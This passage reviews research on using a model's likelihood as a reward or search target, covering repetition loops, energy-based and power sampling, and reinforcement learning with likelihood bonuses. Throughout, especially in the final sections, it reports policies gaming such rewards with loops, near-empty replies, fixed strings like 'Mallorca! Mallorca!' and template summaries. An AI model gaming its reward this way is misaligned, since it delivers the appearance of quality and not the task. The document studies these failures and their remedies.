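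The two studies disagree somewhat about how probable the best text is under the model. The proposal places it near the likelihood of an average sample, while the ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues peaked at a likelihood that very few samples reached. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 without further training. Its random samples are noisier than human text, so choosing more probable text improves quality at first. Both studies still imply that a good reward would be highest at a certain likelihood, which depends on the model and the prompt, instead of always increasing with likelihood.

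### Sums, averages and length

Loops exploit a likelihood reward by filling the text with high-probability tokens. For example, a model might write 50 ordinary tokens with a log-probability of −1.5 each (a probability of 22%), then fall into a loop and write 450 more at −0.05 each (95%).

| Text | Tokens | Sum score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that stops early | 50 | −75 | −1.5 |
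| The same text followed by a loop | 500 | −97.5 | −0.195 |
| Ordinary text throughout | 500 | −750 | −1.5 |

The loop raises the average log-probability per token from −1.5 to about −0.2, so a reward based on the average favors looping. Any token that scores above the current average raises it, and the average approaches −0.05 as the loop continues. The sum falls from −75 to −97.5 because every extra token lowers it, so a reward based on the sum favors shorter text.

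With a minimum length, a model can no longer raise the sum by stopping early, but the sum is then also higher for loops than for ordinary text. Of the 500-token texts, the one with the loop scores −97.5 and the ordinary one −750. A developer who blocks short outputs to prevent empty strings may therefore get loops instead.

A maximum length can also encourage looping. If the next looping token has a probability of 95%, the end token can have at most 5%, so stopping lowers the log-probability by at least 3.0, about as much as 60 more looping tokens at that probability. If a program cuts off long outputs without counting the missing end token, looping up to the limit therefore scores higher than stopping when fewer than about 60 tokens remain. If the looping token's probability reaches 99.9%, this threshold rises to about 6,900 tokens.

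### Whether loops are true modes

When the score is a sum of token log-probabilities and there is no minimum length, loops are probably not the highest-scoring texts. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn story instead of looping. Wider beams generally produced less repetition, largely because they produced shorter texts. This fits the results of exact search, in which the most probable text was often empty. A narrow beam misses the empty text and can end up in a less probable loop.

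Among texts of the same length, a repetition loop must become more probable than ordinary writing once the texts are long enough, because ordinary writing loses substantial log-probability with every informative word, while an established loop loses very little. The most probable text may still not be a loop, since a memorized document or a list of consecutive numbers can be just as predictable, and nobody appears to have run an exact search over fixed-length texts of several hundred tokens. A loop may also not have the highest average log-probability per token, although a sufficiently tight one comes close to the maximum of zero.

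A small change at the point where a loop begins is also often enough to avoid it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) located the start of each loop in texts from pruned models (models with some of their parameters removed). Replacing two tokens there reduced the rate of loops from 5.9% to 0.7% in sampled texts and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy search. Local search can thus miss ordinary continuations that are only a couple of tokens away. Those continuations may not have a higher total likelihood, however, so loops could still be close to the mode for their length.

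### Loops in recent models

Better training data and larger models made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

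Pipis and colleagues attribute many of these loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the writer moves forward 70% of the time and returns to an earlier step 30% of the time. A model that hasn't learned which of five ways forward is correct splits the 70% evenly, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most probable single move, and greedy search makes it every time. The copyright notice likewise became the mode because the probability of the alternatives was split among many options.

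Small models trained on a maze-like task with these probabilities reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases under greedy search, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. In a version with some exploration, one in a thousand training examples did nothing but loop. With these examples included, the probability of going back rose towards 1 the longer a loop lasted.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) also covered closed models. Their LoopBench has 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, including long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi. They compared it with AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so a single loop there adds 3.3 percentage points to the loop rate.

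| Model (reasoning enabled) | Loops on AIME 2025 | Loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 4.7% |

All kinds of models repeated digits in long calculations, but it was mostly reasoning models that repeated sentences. The rate of sentence repetition was 45% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and below 3% for every model without reasoning training.

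The closed models in this test date from 2025, but newer open ones still sometimes loop. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long task in Chinese. With a stricter definition of a loop, the rate was 4% to 6%. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output, such as lists and records, but in none of its responses to prose prompts.

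### Reducing loops

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and it removed most loops in the tests by Pipis and colleagues. But it doesn't help the model find the right step. On the maze task with exploration, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

Another option is to lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) applied such a penalty to a pruned reasoning model on coding problems. Responses still looping at the length limit fell from 44 to 25, and solved problems rose from 71 to 86. But a strong penalty also suppresses words that a text needs to repeat. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that wrote "I cannot help with thus" because the penalty had lowered the score of "that" too far.

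A fixed penalty also fails once the model is confident enough. With top-p sampling at 0.9, Chen and Wang calculate that lowering the looping token's score by 3 only raises the probability at which it becomes the sole option from 0.9 to 0.9945. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes DRY, a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at line breaks, colons and similar marks, so loops made of short lines can escape it. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats, which cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0 across 1,800 structured outputs. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Replacing DRY's own penalty with theirs avoided that loss and left one loop that ran to the limit.

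These methods change which tokens the program selects but not the model's probabilities. A reward computed from those probabilities therefore still favours loops, and changing that requires training.

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. The loss is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.1 at p = 0.1. In the first stage, the unwanted tokens are all earlier words in the passage except the correct next one. In the second, the model writes its own continuations and the loss applies to words in repeated sequences. The two stages reduced the share of four-word sequences that were repeats from 44.2% to 5.8% under greedy search, but made the model slightly worse at predicting human text. Human judges preferred its outputs to the standard model's in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search.

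Xu and colleagues later found that even after unlikelihood training, a sentence becomes more probable with each copy, an effect called self-reinforcement. Their method, DITTO, trains a model on artificially repeated sentences to halve a word's probability with each new copy. The probability of repeating a sentence then drops quickly as copies accumulate. DITTO left more repeated four-word sequences than unlikelihood training did (22.0% against 7.6% in their tests), but judges preferred its greedy outputs 65% of the time. A scorer trained this way should give loops a much worse average score, although Xu and colleagues tested the method only for writing text.

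More recent work trains on examples of good and bad outputs. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used looping transcriptions as the rejected examples in preference training for models that transcribe scanned documents. This reduced the rate of loops by up to 87.6%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on 200 clean long texts lowered its loop rate on the Chinese task from 20% to 0%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded each step of a solution separately and lowered the loop rate on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 26.5%, though its broad definition of looping includes frequent self-correction.

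A model may produce fewer loops and still have the underlying mechanism. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied the internal activity associated with repetition in 23 models and tracked its changes during controlled training runs. Fine-tuning on example texts substantially altered the structure of this activity, while training on rewards mostly left the structure in place and changed how often and how strongly the model used it.

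## Sampling from energy-based and sharpened models

The searches described so far build a text from left to right, using the model's probability for each next token. Some generative models offer no such step-by-step probabilities. An energy-based model takes a complete output, such as an image, and assigns it a single number called its energy, which is lower for more probable outputs:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

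Here U(x) is the energy, and the normaliser Z is the sum of exp(−U(x)) over all possible outputs. Computing this sum for images is infeasible, so the exact probability of any one image is unknown. But log p(x) = −U(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every output, so ranking outputs from lowest to highest energy also ranks them from most to least likely. The negative energy can therefore serve as a likelihood reward.

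### Sampling by small random changes

Programs sample from these models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some output and repeatedly changes it at random. The rule for the changes ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each output in proportion to its probability.

For images, the usual rule is the Langevin step:

x_new = x − (ε²/2) · ∇U(x) + ε · z

The gradient ∇U(x) points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the middle term moves the image towards lower energy. The last term adds fresh random noise z to every pixel, and ε sets the size of the step. With small steps, the chain approximately samples from p, whereas without the noise it would just search for the most probable image nearby.

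The Metropolis–Hastings rule also works for text. It draws a changed output x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

min(1, [exp(−U(x′)) · q(x | x′)] / [exp(−U(x)) · q(x′ | x)])

If the chain rejects x′, it stays at x for that step. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The q terms correct for changes that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. When the q terms are equal, the chain accepts every proposal that lowers the energy and about 37% of those that raise it by 1.

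Both rules work only when run for long enough, which can be impractical for outputs with thousands of pixels or tokens.

### What longer chains find

Energy-based models need sampling during training as well. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains that although the likelihood is intractable, one can estimate its gradient with samples from Markov chains. Each update lowers the energy of some training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the current model. Since every update needs new samples, researchers keep the chains short.

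Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, examined the effect of this shortcut by training models on digits, flowers, faces and small photographs with chains of 100 Langevin steps that started from random noise. After training, 100 steps from noise produced realistic and varied images. When the chains ran for much longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, and their energy fell well below that of the training images. Researchers had missed the same defect in earlier energy-based models because they had looked only at short chains.

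This happens because training raises the energy only where the chains stop, and a chain of 100 steps stops among realistic images. The energy keeps falling beyond those images, but the chains never get that far, so training doesn't correct it there. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the network adjusts the slope of its energy so that a chain covers the average distance from a noise image to a real one in exactly the number of steps it is given. Training with longer chains doesn't help by itself, because the network makes the slope gentler and the chains still end in the same place.

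This failure is worse than the empty translations, which were rare among random samples. In these image models, the long chains are attempts at fair sampling, so most of the probability seems to lie on bad images. This evidence is approximate, because even long chains rarely cross from one group of images to another. A developer who checked the model with short chains would see good samples and have no warning that a stronger optimiser would find bad ones.

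Nijkamp and colleagues fixed the problem by tuning the noise. With enough noise in each step, chains can no longer follow a fixed route set by the network, so training has to produce an energy that balances the noise. They also kept a bank of 10,000 images and continued their chains from one update to the next, running 500 steps each time. Starting from noise would have taken about 20,000 steps per update. The resulting models were the first of their kind whose long-run samples looked realistic. But realistic samples don't show what the single lowest-energy image looks like.

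### The images of highest density

For other image models, researchers can compute or closely estimate the likelihood, and the most probable images are plain. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. All three gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new kind of image is simpler than the training images.

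*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that targets high-density images directly. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it, with some randomness at each step. The sampler follows this procedure down to a chosen noise level, then finishes without randomness, aiming for the most probable clean image that fits the noisy one. The method is exact only for Gaussian data, but on CIFAR-10 its images were still more probable than all 512 ordinary samples they were compared with.

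The output depended on when the sampler switched. Switching early, with a lot of noise left, tended to give blank images. Switching later gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons, and switching near the end gave blurry photographs. In a separate test on photographs of faces, adding blur always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Images that compress well also had higher likelihoods, with a 97% correlation between higher likelihood and less information in the image file. The test included heavily blurred copies, which probably strengthens the correlation, but the direction is clear. A reward based on this likelihood would encourage a policy to remove detail.

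A model's mode can be far denser than its ordinary samples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model draws each number independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey. Its samples all look like coloured static, but its densest image is plain grey, with a log-density about 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample (half the number of dimensions). The grey image is thus around 10⁶⁶⁷ times as dense, yet in practice sampling will never produce it, because almost all the volume lies elsewhere.

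In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed the same explanation for the house numbers: real images lie in the typical set, which need not overlap with the regions of highest density. Their test therefore rejects inputs whose likelihood is far above or below the values the model gives to familiar data. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where high likelihood had been misleading.

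Rewarding typicality would remove the incentive to produce blank images, but a strong optimiser could still exploit it because it reduces an image to one number. The likelihood of static is too low and that of plain grey is too high, so some image that is part static and part grey should have a typical likelihood. Selective sampling had a related weakness in text.

### Densities and coordinates

Continuous outputs have a further problem, which is that their most probable point depends on the units of measurement. A density is probability per unit of volume, and stretching the scale in one place spreads the same probability over more volume. If y = f(x) is a new way of recording x, then

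density of y = density of x / |f′(x)|

If the brightness x of a single-pixel image is equally likely to be anything from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the density is the same at every brightness. If a program stores x² instead, the density is highest at black, and if it stores √x, the density is highest at white. The images and their frequencies are the same in all three cases. Real image formats also store brightness on nonlinear scales, so this effect arises in practice.

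*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this argument against using low density to spot unusual data, and notes that it applies even to a model with no errors. It applies equally to using high density as a reward, because the change of scale alters a reward equal to the log-density. Ordinary sampling is unaffected, because the change of scale doesn't alter the probability of any set of images. A KL penalty is also unaffected, because it compares two models' densities at the same point, where the factor f′(x) cancels.

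This difficulty does not arise for text, because tokens are discrete and renaming them leaves their probabilities unchanged. It also does not explain all of the image results. Digital pixels take whole-number values, and PixelCNNs, one of the three kinds of model that assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers, give those values ordinary probabilities.

### Energies for text

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They don't directly define a probability for a whole sentence, because their predictions at different positions can be inconsistent. For example, a model might give a 99% chance that two words match whenever it predicts the first from the second, but only a 50% chance whenever it predicts the second from the first. No single distribution over word pairs has both properties.

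*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) turns masked language models into energy-based models by defining two energies for a sentence. The first is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each word when that word alone is hidden. The second uses the model's raw scores instead, before they are converted into probabilities. To sample, the program hides one word, lets the model propose a replacement, computes the energy of the new sentence, and accepts or rejects the replacement using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. This is slow because scoring a 40-word sentence once takes 40 runs of the network. Accepting every replacement is faster but produced worse text.

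Low energy correlated with high BLEU scores in translation and with fluency in open-ended text. Concentrating the distribution around its mode produced translations about as good as those of an established method for masked models. These results are encouraging for likelihood as a guide, but the sampler cannot reach the easiest exploit, the empty string, because it replaces words in a text of fixed length. Repetition remains a possible weakness, because a masked word is easy to guess when the same phrase appears elsewhere in the sentence.

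### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of seeking likely text. Karan and Du sample whole answers from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α, where p is an ordinary language model and α is greater than 1. This is an energy-based model with energy −α · log p(x) and an unknown normaliser. Training with a KL-penalised likelihood reward targets the same distribution, but they sample from it without further training.

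Power sampling raises the probability of each complete text to the power α and then rescales, whereas lowering the temperature does this to the next-token probabilities at every step. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time and then has only one possible continuation. It begins with B 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two continuations, so each complete text beginning with B has a probability of 30%. With α = 4, lowering the temperature picks A only 16% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. Power sampling picks A 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 2 × 0.3⁴, the combined weight of the two texts beginning with B.

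*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the difference as an extra factor for each token, equal to the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the example, the factor is 1 for A and 2 · 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for B. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree only when the rescaling factors from each step have the same product for every text. The earlier example of a coin with independent flips meets this condition.

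Computing the factor exactly would mean going through every possible continuation, so Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature of 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The acceptance rule decides between the old text and the new one.
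4. After ten such proposals, the model adds the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

If the proposals came from the model at its normal temperature, the chance of accepting a rewrite of equal length would be the ratio of its probability to the original's, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, a rewrite half as probable as the original would be accepted one time in eight. For an answer of average length, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

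The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The last column is for models trained on mathematics problems with known answers using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
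| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

These are large gains for a method that uses only the model's own probabilities, but low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The GRPO version of Phi is also a poor baseline, because it did worse on programming than the model before GRPO training. Power sampling still beat low temperature in every row. Its answers also stayed varied, as it solved more MATH500 problems than the GRPO model when each had several attempts.

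Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500, though accuracy changed little once α reached 2. They expected an intermediate value to work best and don't claim that more likelihood is always better.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

In these results, the average answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B grew from 600 tokens to 679 when p was raised to the fourth power. This doesn't fit the theory, according to which the change should strengthen the sum score's preference for short answers.

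Talwar and colleagues' explanation is that the samplers never get close to p^α. They ran the Metropolis–Hastings chain for 400 steps. As α rose, it got stuck at probable texts and accepted almost nothing except improvements. They also tested the method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops a population of partial answers in parallel. It is 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. With a population of 64, however, a handful of candidates soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final answers had only six different beginnings among them. Keeping the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens worked about as well, scoring 70.0% against 70.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B and tying at 76.9% for its instruction-tuned version.

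Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by fine-tuning models towards p^α, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short, degenerate answers. The instruction-tuned version did not, and its scores of 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were the best of any method they tried on that model. They attribute the difference between the two versions to instruction tuning, which teaches a model how long an answer should be. On Phi, the fine-tuned model scored higher on MATH500 than low-temperature sampling but lower than Power-SMC.

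This weakens the counter-case as a defence of likelihood rewards but doesn't affect the accuracy gains. Power sampling avoided the short answers because its search was too limited to find them. The same comparison shows how much length matters even under mild selection. When Talwar and colleagues drew several low-temperature answers from the base model and kept the one with the highest sum score, accuracy was 62.6%, slightly below the 63.1% for a single answer. Keeping the one with the highest average score gave 67.2%.

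### Larger exponents

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when a larger α helps. For a given question, let P be the chance that an answer drawn from the power distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Then

dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ

Sharpening thus helps as long as correct answers are, on average, more probable than incorrect ones. But δ changes with α, because the averages are taken over the sharpened distribution. As α grows, δ approaches the gap between the most probable correct answer and the most probable incorrect one. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall. An empty or cut-off reply counts as incorrect, so if one of these is the mode, exact sampling will almost always return it once α is large enough, even if mild sharpening worked well.

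They tried exponents α of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 problems from MATH500, using Karan and Du's sampler. One problem needed α = 16 to reach its best accuracy, while another was already at 100% with α = 2. The best single setting for all the problems was α = 2, which fell short of each problem's own optimum by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 17 for α = 4. Twenty problems is a small test set, and the sampler is probably far from its target at high exponents, so the results are weak evidence about the true distribution at α = 16.

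The remedy raises α for a question when the more probable answers also agree with one another, and lowers it when they don't. This increased the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 74.8% to 81.4%. The method also takes a majority vote among its samples, which the fixed-α version did not, so the vote may account for part of the gain. Both the vote and the adjustment of α use agreement between answers, which is information that a single answer's likelihood doesn't contain.

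Voting and sharpening can also work against each other. Suppose three solutions, each with a probability of 20%, lead to the correct answer, and one solution, with a probability of 30%, leads to a wrong answer. The correct answer wins a vote by 60 to 30. At α = 4, the wrong solution outweighs the three correct ones combined. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in practice. They drew eight answers per problem and weighted each vote as the power distribution with α = 4 would. Scores were lower than with equal votes in seven of nine combinations of model and test.

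The largest drop was 18.5 points, for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on olympiad-style mathematics, where equal votes scored 34.1% and likelihood-weighted votes scored 15.7%. The weighted vote also did worse than taking the first answer without a vote, which scored 21.5%. Yang and colleagues reduced the largest drop to 1.0 point by replacing each answer's likelihood with its rank among the eight and giving no extra credit above the 75th percentile. This cap removes the incentive to seek out extreme likelihoods.

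### Harder and more open-ended tasks

On harder problems, power sampling has produced the kind of degenerate text expected from favouring low-energy sequences. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method with α = 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. Accuracy on the 2022–2024 problems was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling and below the 11.1% of greedy search. On the 2025 problems it was 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy search. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The model seldom solved these problems before sharpening, so there were few correct answers to favour.

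There is less evidence on open-ended tasks. Karan and Du used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's replies to 805 everyday requests with its own. Power sampling raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1% to 8.6%, while low-temperature sampling lowered it to 5.3%. For Phi, low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling (18.2% against 17.7%). Karan and Du had to make the proposals less sharp for this test by raising their temperature from 0.25 to 0.5.

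Creative writing seems to benefit from flattening a model's distribution instead of sharpening it. *PowerFlow* (2026) trains models to match a reshaped version of their own distribution, and it flattens the distribution for poems, jokes and stories. According to the paper, this made the outputs of instruction-tuned models both more varied and better.

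## Rewarding text for its likelihood under a frozen model

Search and sampling do not change the model and start over with each prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after each batch, so small shifts towards more probable text can add up over thousands of batches.

### Early uses in summaries and translations

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi et al., 2021) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles without example summaries. Part of the reward measured coverage by how well a second model could use the summary to guess keywords blanked out of the article. The rest measured fluency by the log-probability that a frozen GPT-2, fine-tuned on news, gave the summary, rescaled linearly to between about 0 and 1. Coverage had five times the weight of fluency.

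The summariser soon learned to write bad summaries that scored well, so the researchers added three "guard rails". Each subtracted 2 points from the total score, which was more than the maximum fluency score. They penalised summaries that repeated any three-word sequence, never reached the end token, or followed a template. The template rule applied when the same word had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. The researchers added it because the model was writing summaries of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", which earned a little coverage for almost any article. Each guard rail still caught between 2% and 5% of the finished models' summaries.

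Even with these rules, the fluency score did not reliably reflect grammar. The finished summaries averaged 0.627, slightly above the 0.612 for human-written ones, but a manual check found ungrammatical sentences in 18% of the finished summaries. An older system trained on human summaries scored lower, at 0.508, yet only 7% of its summaries were ungrammatical. Scores for headlines by professional journalists also varied widely. "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scored 0.16, while a plain sentence about Carlos Ghosn's first public appearance since his arrest scored 0.75.

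Without safeguards, the outcome can be much worse. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained working translation models on various automatic quality metrics. One of these, BARTScore, rates a translation by its probability under BART, a text-generating model. For each sentence, the translation model generated 12 candidates, and training shifted probability towards those that scored better.

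In the English–German model, BARTScore rose 92% of the way to its maximum of zero in fewer than 2,000 updates, while BLEU fell to zero. The German–English model translated 141 of about 3,000 test sentences as the same string of "Mallorca! Mallorca!" and another 137 as a near-identical one. Yan and colleagues suggest that a metric based on generation probabilities favours whatever is easy to generate. When they also tried the reverse score, the probability of the human translation given the machine's, the translator learned to add a fixed suffix to its translations, because the extra text did not lower the score.

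The learned metric BLEURT also failed, leading the English–German model to produce the same praise of a hotel's location and staff for 689 different sentences. Hotel reviews were common in the training data. Mixing in ordinary training on human translations prevented this collapse, as did combining BLEURT with another metric. Yan and colleagues tested these remedies only on BLEURT, so it is unclear how well they would work for BARTScore.

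### A bonus derived from Bayes' rule

Yoon and colleagues ran a cleaner test, repeating the same training with and without a likelihood term. They were trying to fix failures such as a model answering with only five numbers. In another of their examples, a user asked for an explanation of a Python function without any word appearing more than five times, and a model trained only on automatic constraint checks replied "config".

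Their argument for a likelihood term applies Bayes' rule in the same way as the search for the most probable output with a given attribute. Here the constraints c are the attribute, and the most probable reply y to a request x is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the reply satisfies the constraints, which a program can check. The second is the reply's log-probability given the request alone, which the checks don't measure. The reply "config" satisfies the constraint but is a very improbable way to explain a function. Results from three pairs of OLMo 3 models fit this account. Each pair compared a model before and after reinforcement learning that included constraint checks. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints, but its replies were worse and less probable given the request alone.

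The argument has two weaknesses. It leads to the single most probable reply, and earlier searches showed that a model's most probable output can be worthless. It also requires the sum score, whereas Yoon and colleagues used the average score, ℓ. The average can favour repetitive loops, though the sum would have favoured short replies, which were already part of the problem.

Their direct version of the reward is

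r = v + α · exp(ℓ) if v > 0, and r = 0 otherwise

Here v is the fraction of constraints satisfied, and the frozen starting model computes ℓ from the request without its constraints. Since exp(ℓ) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus can't exceed α, which is 0.1. A reply qualifies for the bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, even if the prompt contains five.

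The same quantity, exp(ℓ), is one divided by perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency. Researchers who use perplexity for evaluation have also noticed its weakness. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several continuations under a 13-billion-parameter model. A string of repetitions and a very simple text scored best, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way scored worst.

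### What the policy learned

Yoon and colleagues tested the direct bonus on Qwen3-1.7B, without a chain of thought. They trained the model for four epochs on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and limited replies to 2,048 tokens. The table gives results on IFBench, a separate set of prompts with checkable constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per reply |
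|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised likelihood, but quality ended up even lower than with the checks alone. The policy had been writing too little, and now it wrote long, repetitive replies. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177, though some of that drop is due to length, since longer texts repeat more pairs. The greater length and repetition are both consistent with the average score being higher for long loops.

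Quality was also poor at very low likelihood, as with the policy trained only on checks. This pattern resembles the likelihood trap, in which human ratings rose with likelihood and then fell. The comparison is loose because the policies in the table differ in more than the likelihood of their replies.

The exponential makes the incentive worse for replies that are already predictable, because they gain more from each further increase in score. Raising the average score from −1.5 to −1.4 adds 0.0023 to the bonus, while raising it from −0.2 to −0.1 adds 0.0086.

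### How a gain of 0.03 could matter

At the average scores in the table, the bonus grew only from about 0.022 to 0.051, while satisfying every constraint is worth 1. The likely reason that so small a gain mattered lies in GRPO, the training algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies and turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that reply. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, is

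advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Yoon and colleagues used groups of eight replies and the verl toolkit. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, division by the standard deviation is on unless users turn it off, and Yoon and colleagues do not mention turning it off.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work out how this normalization affects a small bonus. Suppose all the replies in a group get the same main reward, and each also gets a bonus α · b, where α is a fixed weight and b varies between replies. Subtracting the group mean removes the main reward and leaves only differences in the bonus. These differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to α, so dividing one by the other cancels α (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A bonus weighted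 0.1 then has the same effect as one weighted 10.

For example, suppose all eight replies satisfy their constraints. Seven are ordinary and earn a bonus of 0.022, and one is a loop that earns 0.051. The loop gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35. The advantages would be the same if there were no bonus and one reply passed a check while seven failed.

The bonus matters much less in a mixed group. If four replies fail their only constraint and the loop is among the four that pass, the loop's advantage is 0.97, and the other passing replies get 0.92. The bonus therefore has the most influence in groups where the checks don't distinguish between replies, which would produce no reward signal with the checks alone. Yoon and colleagues do not report how common such groups were, so the size of this effect in their run is unknown.

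The same amplification appears with other rewards. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward depends on how many people named a recommended item. If only one reply in a group contains a named item, its advantage is the same whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that controlled output length did not. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when every answer in a group is wrong, a bonus for brevity can reinforce a wrong answer just for being short.

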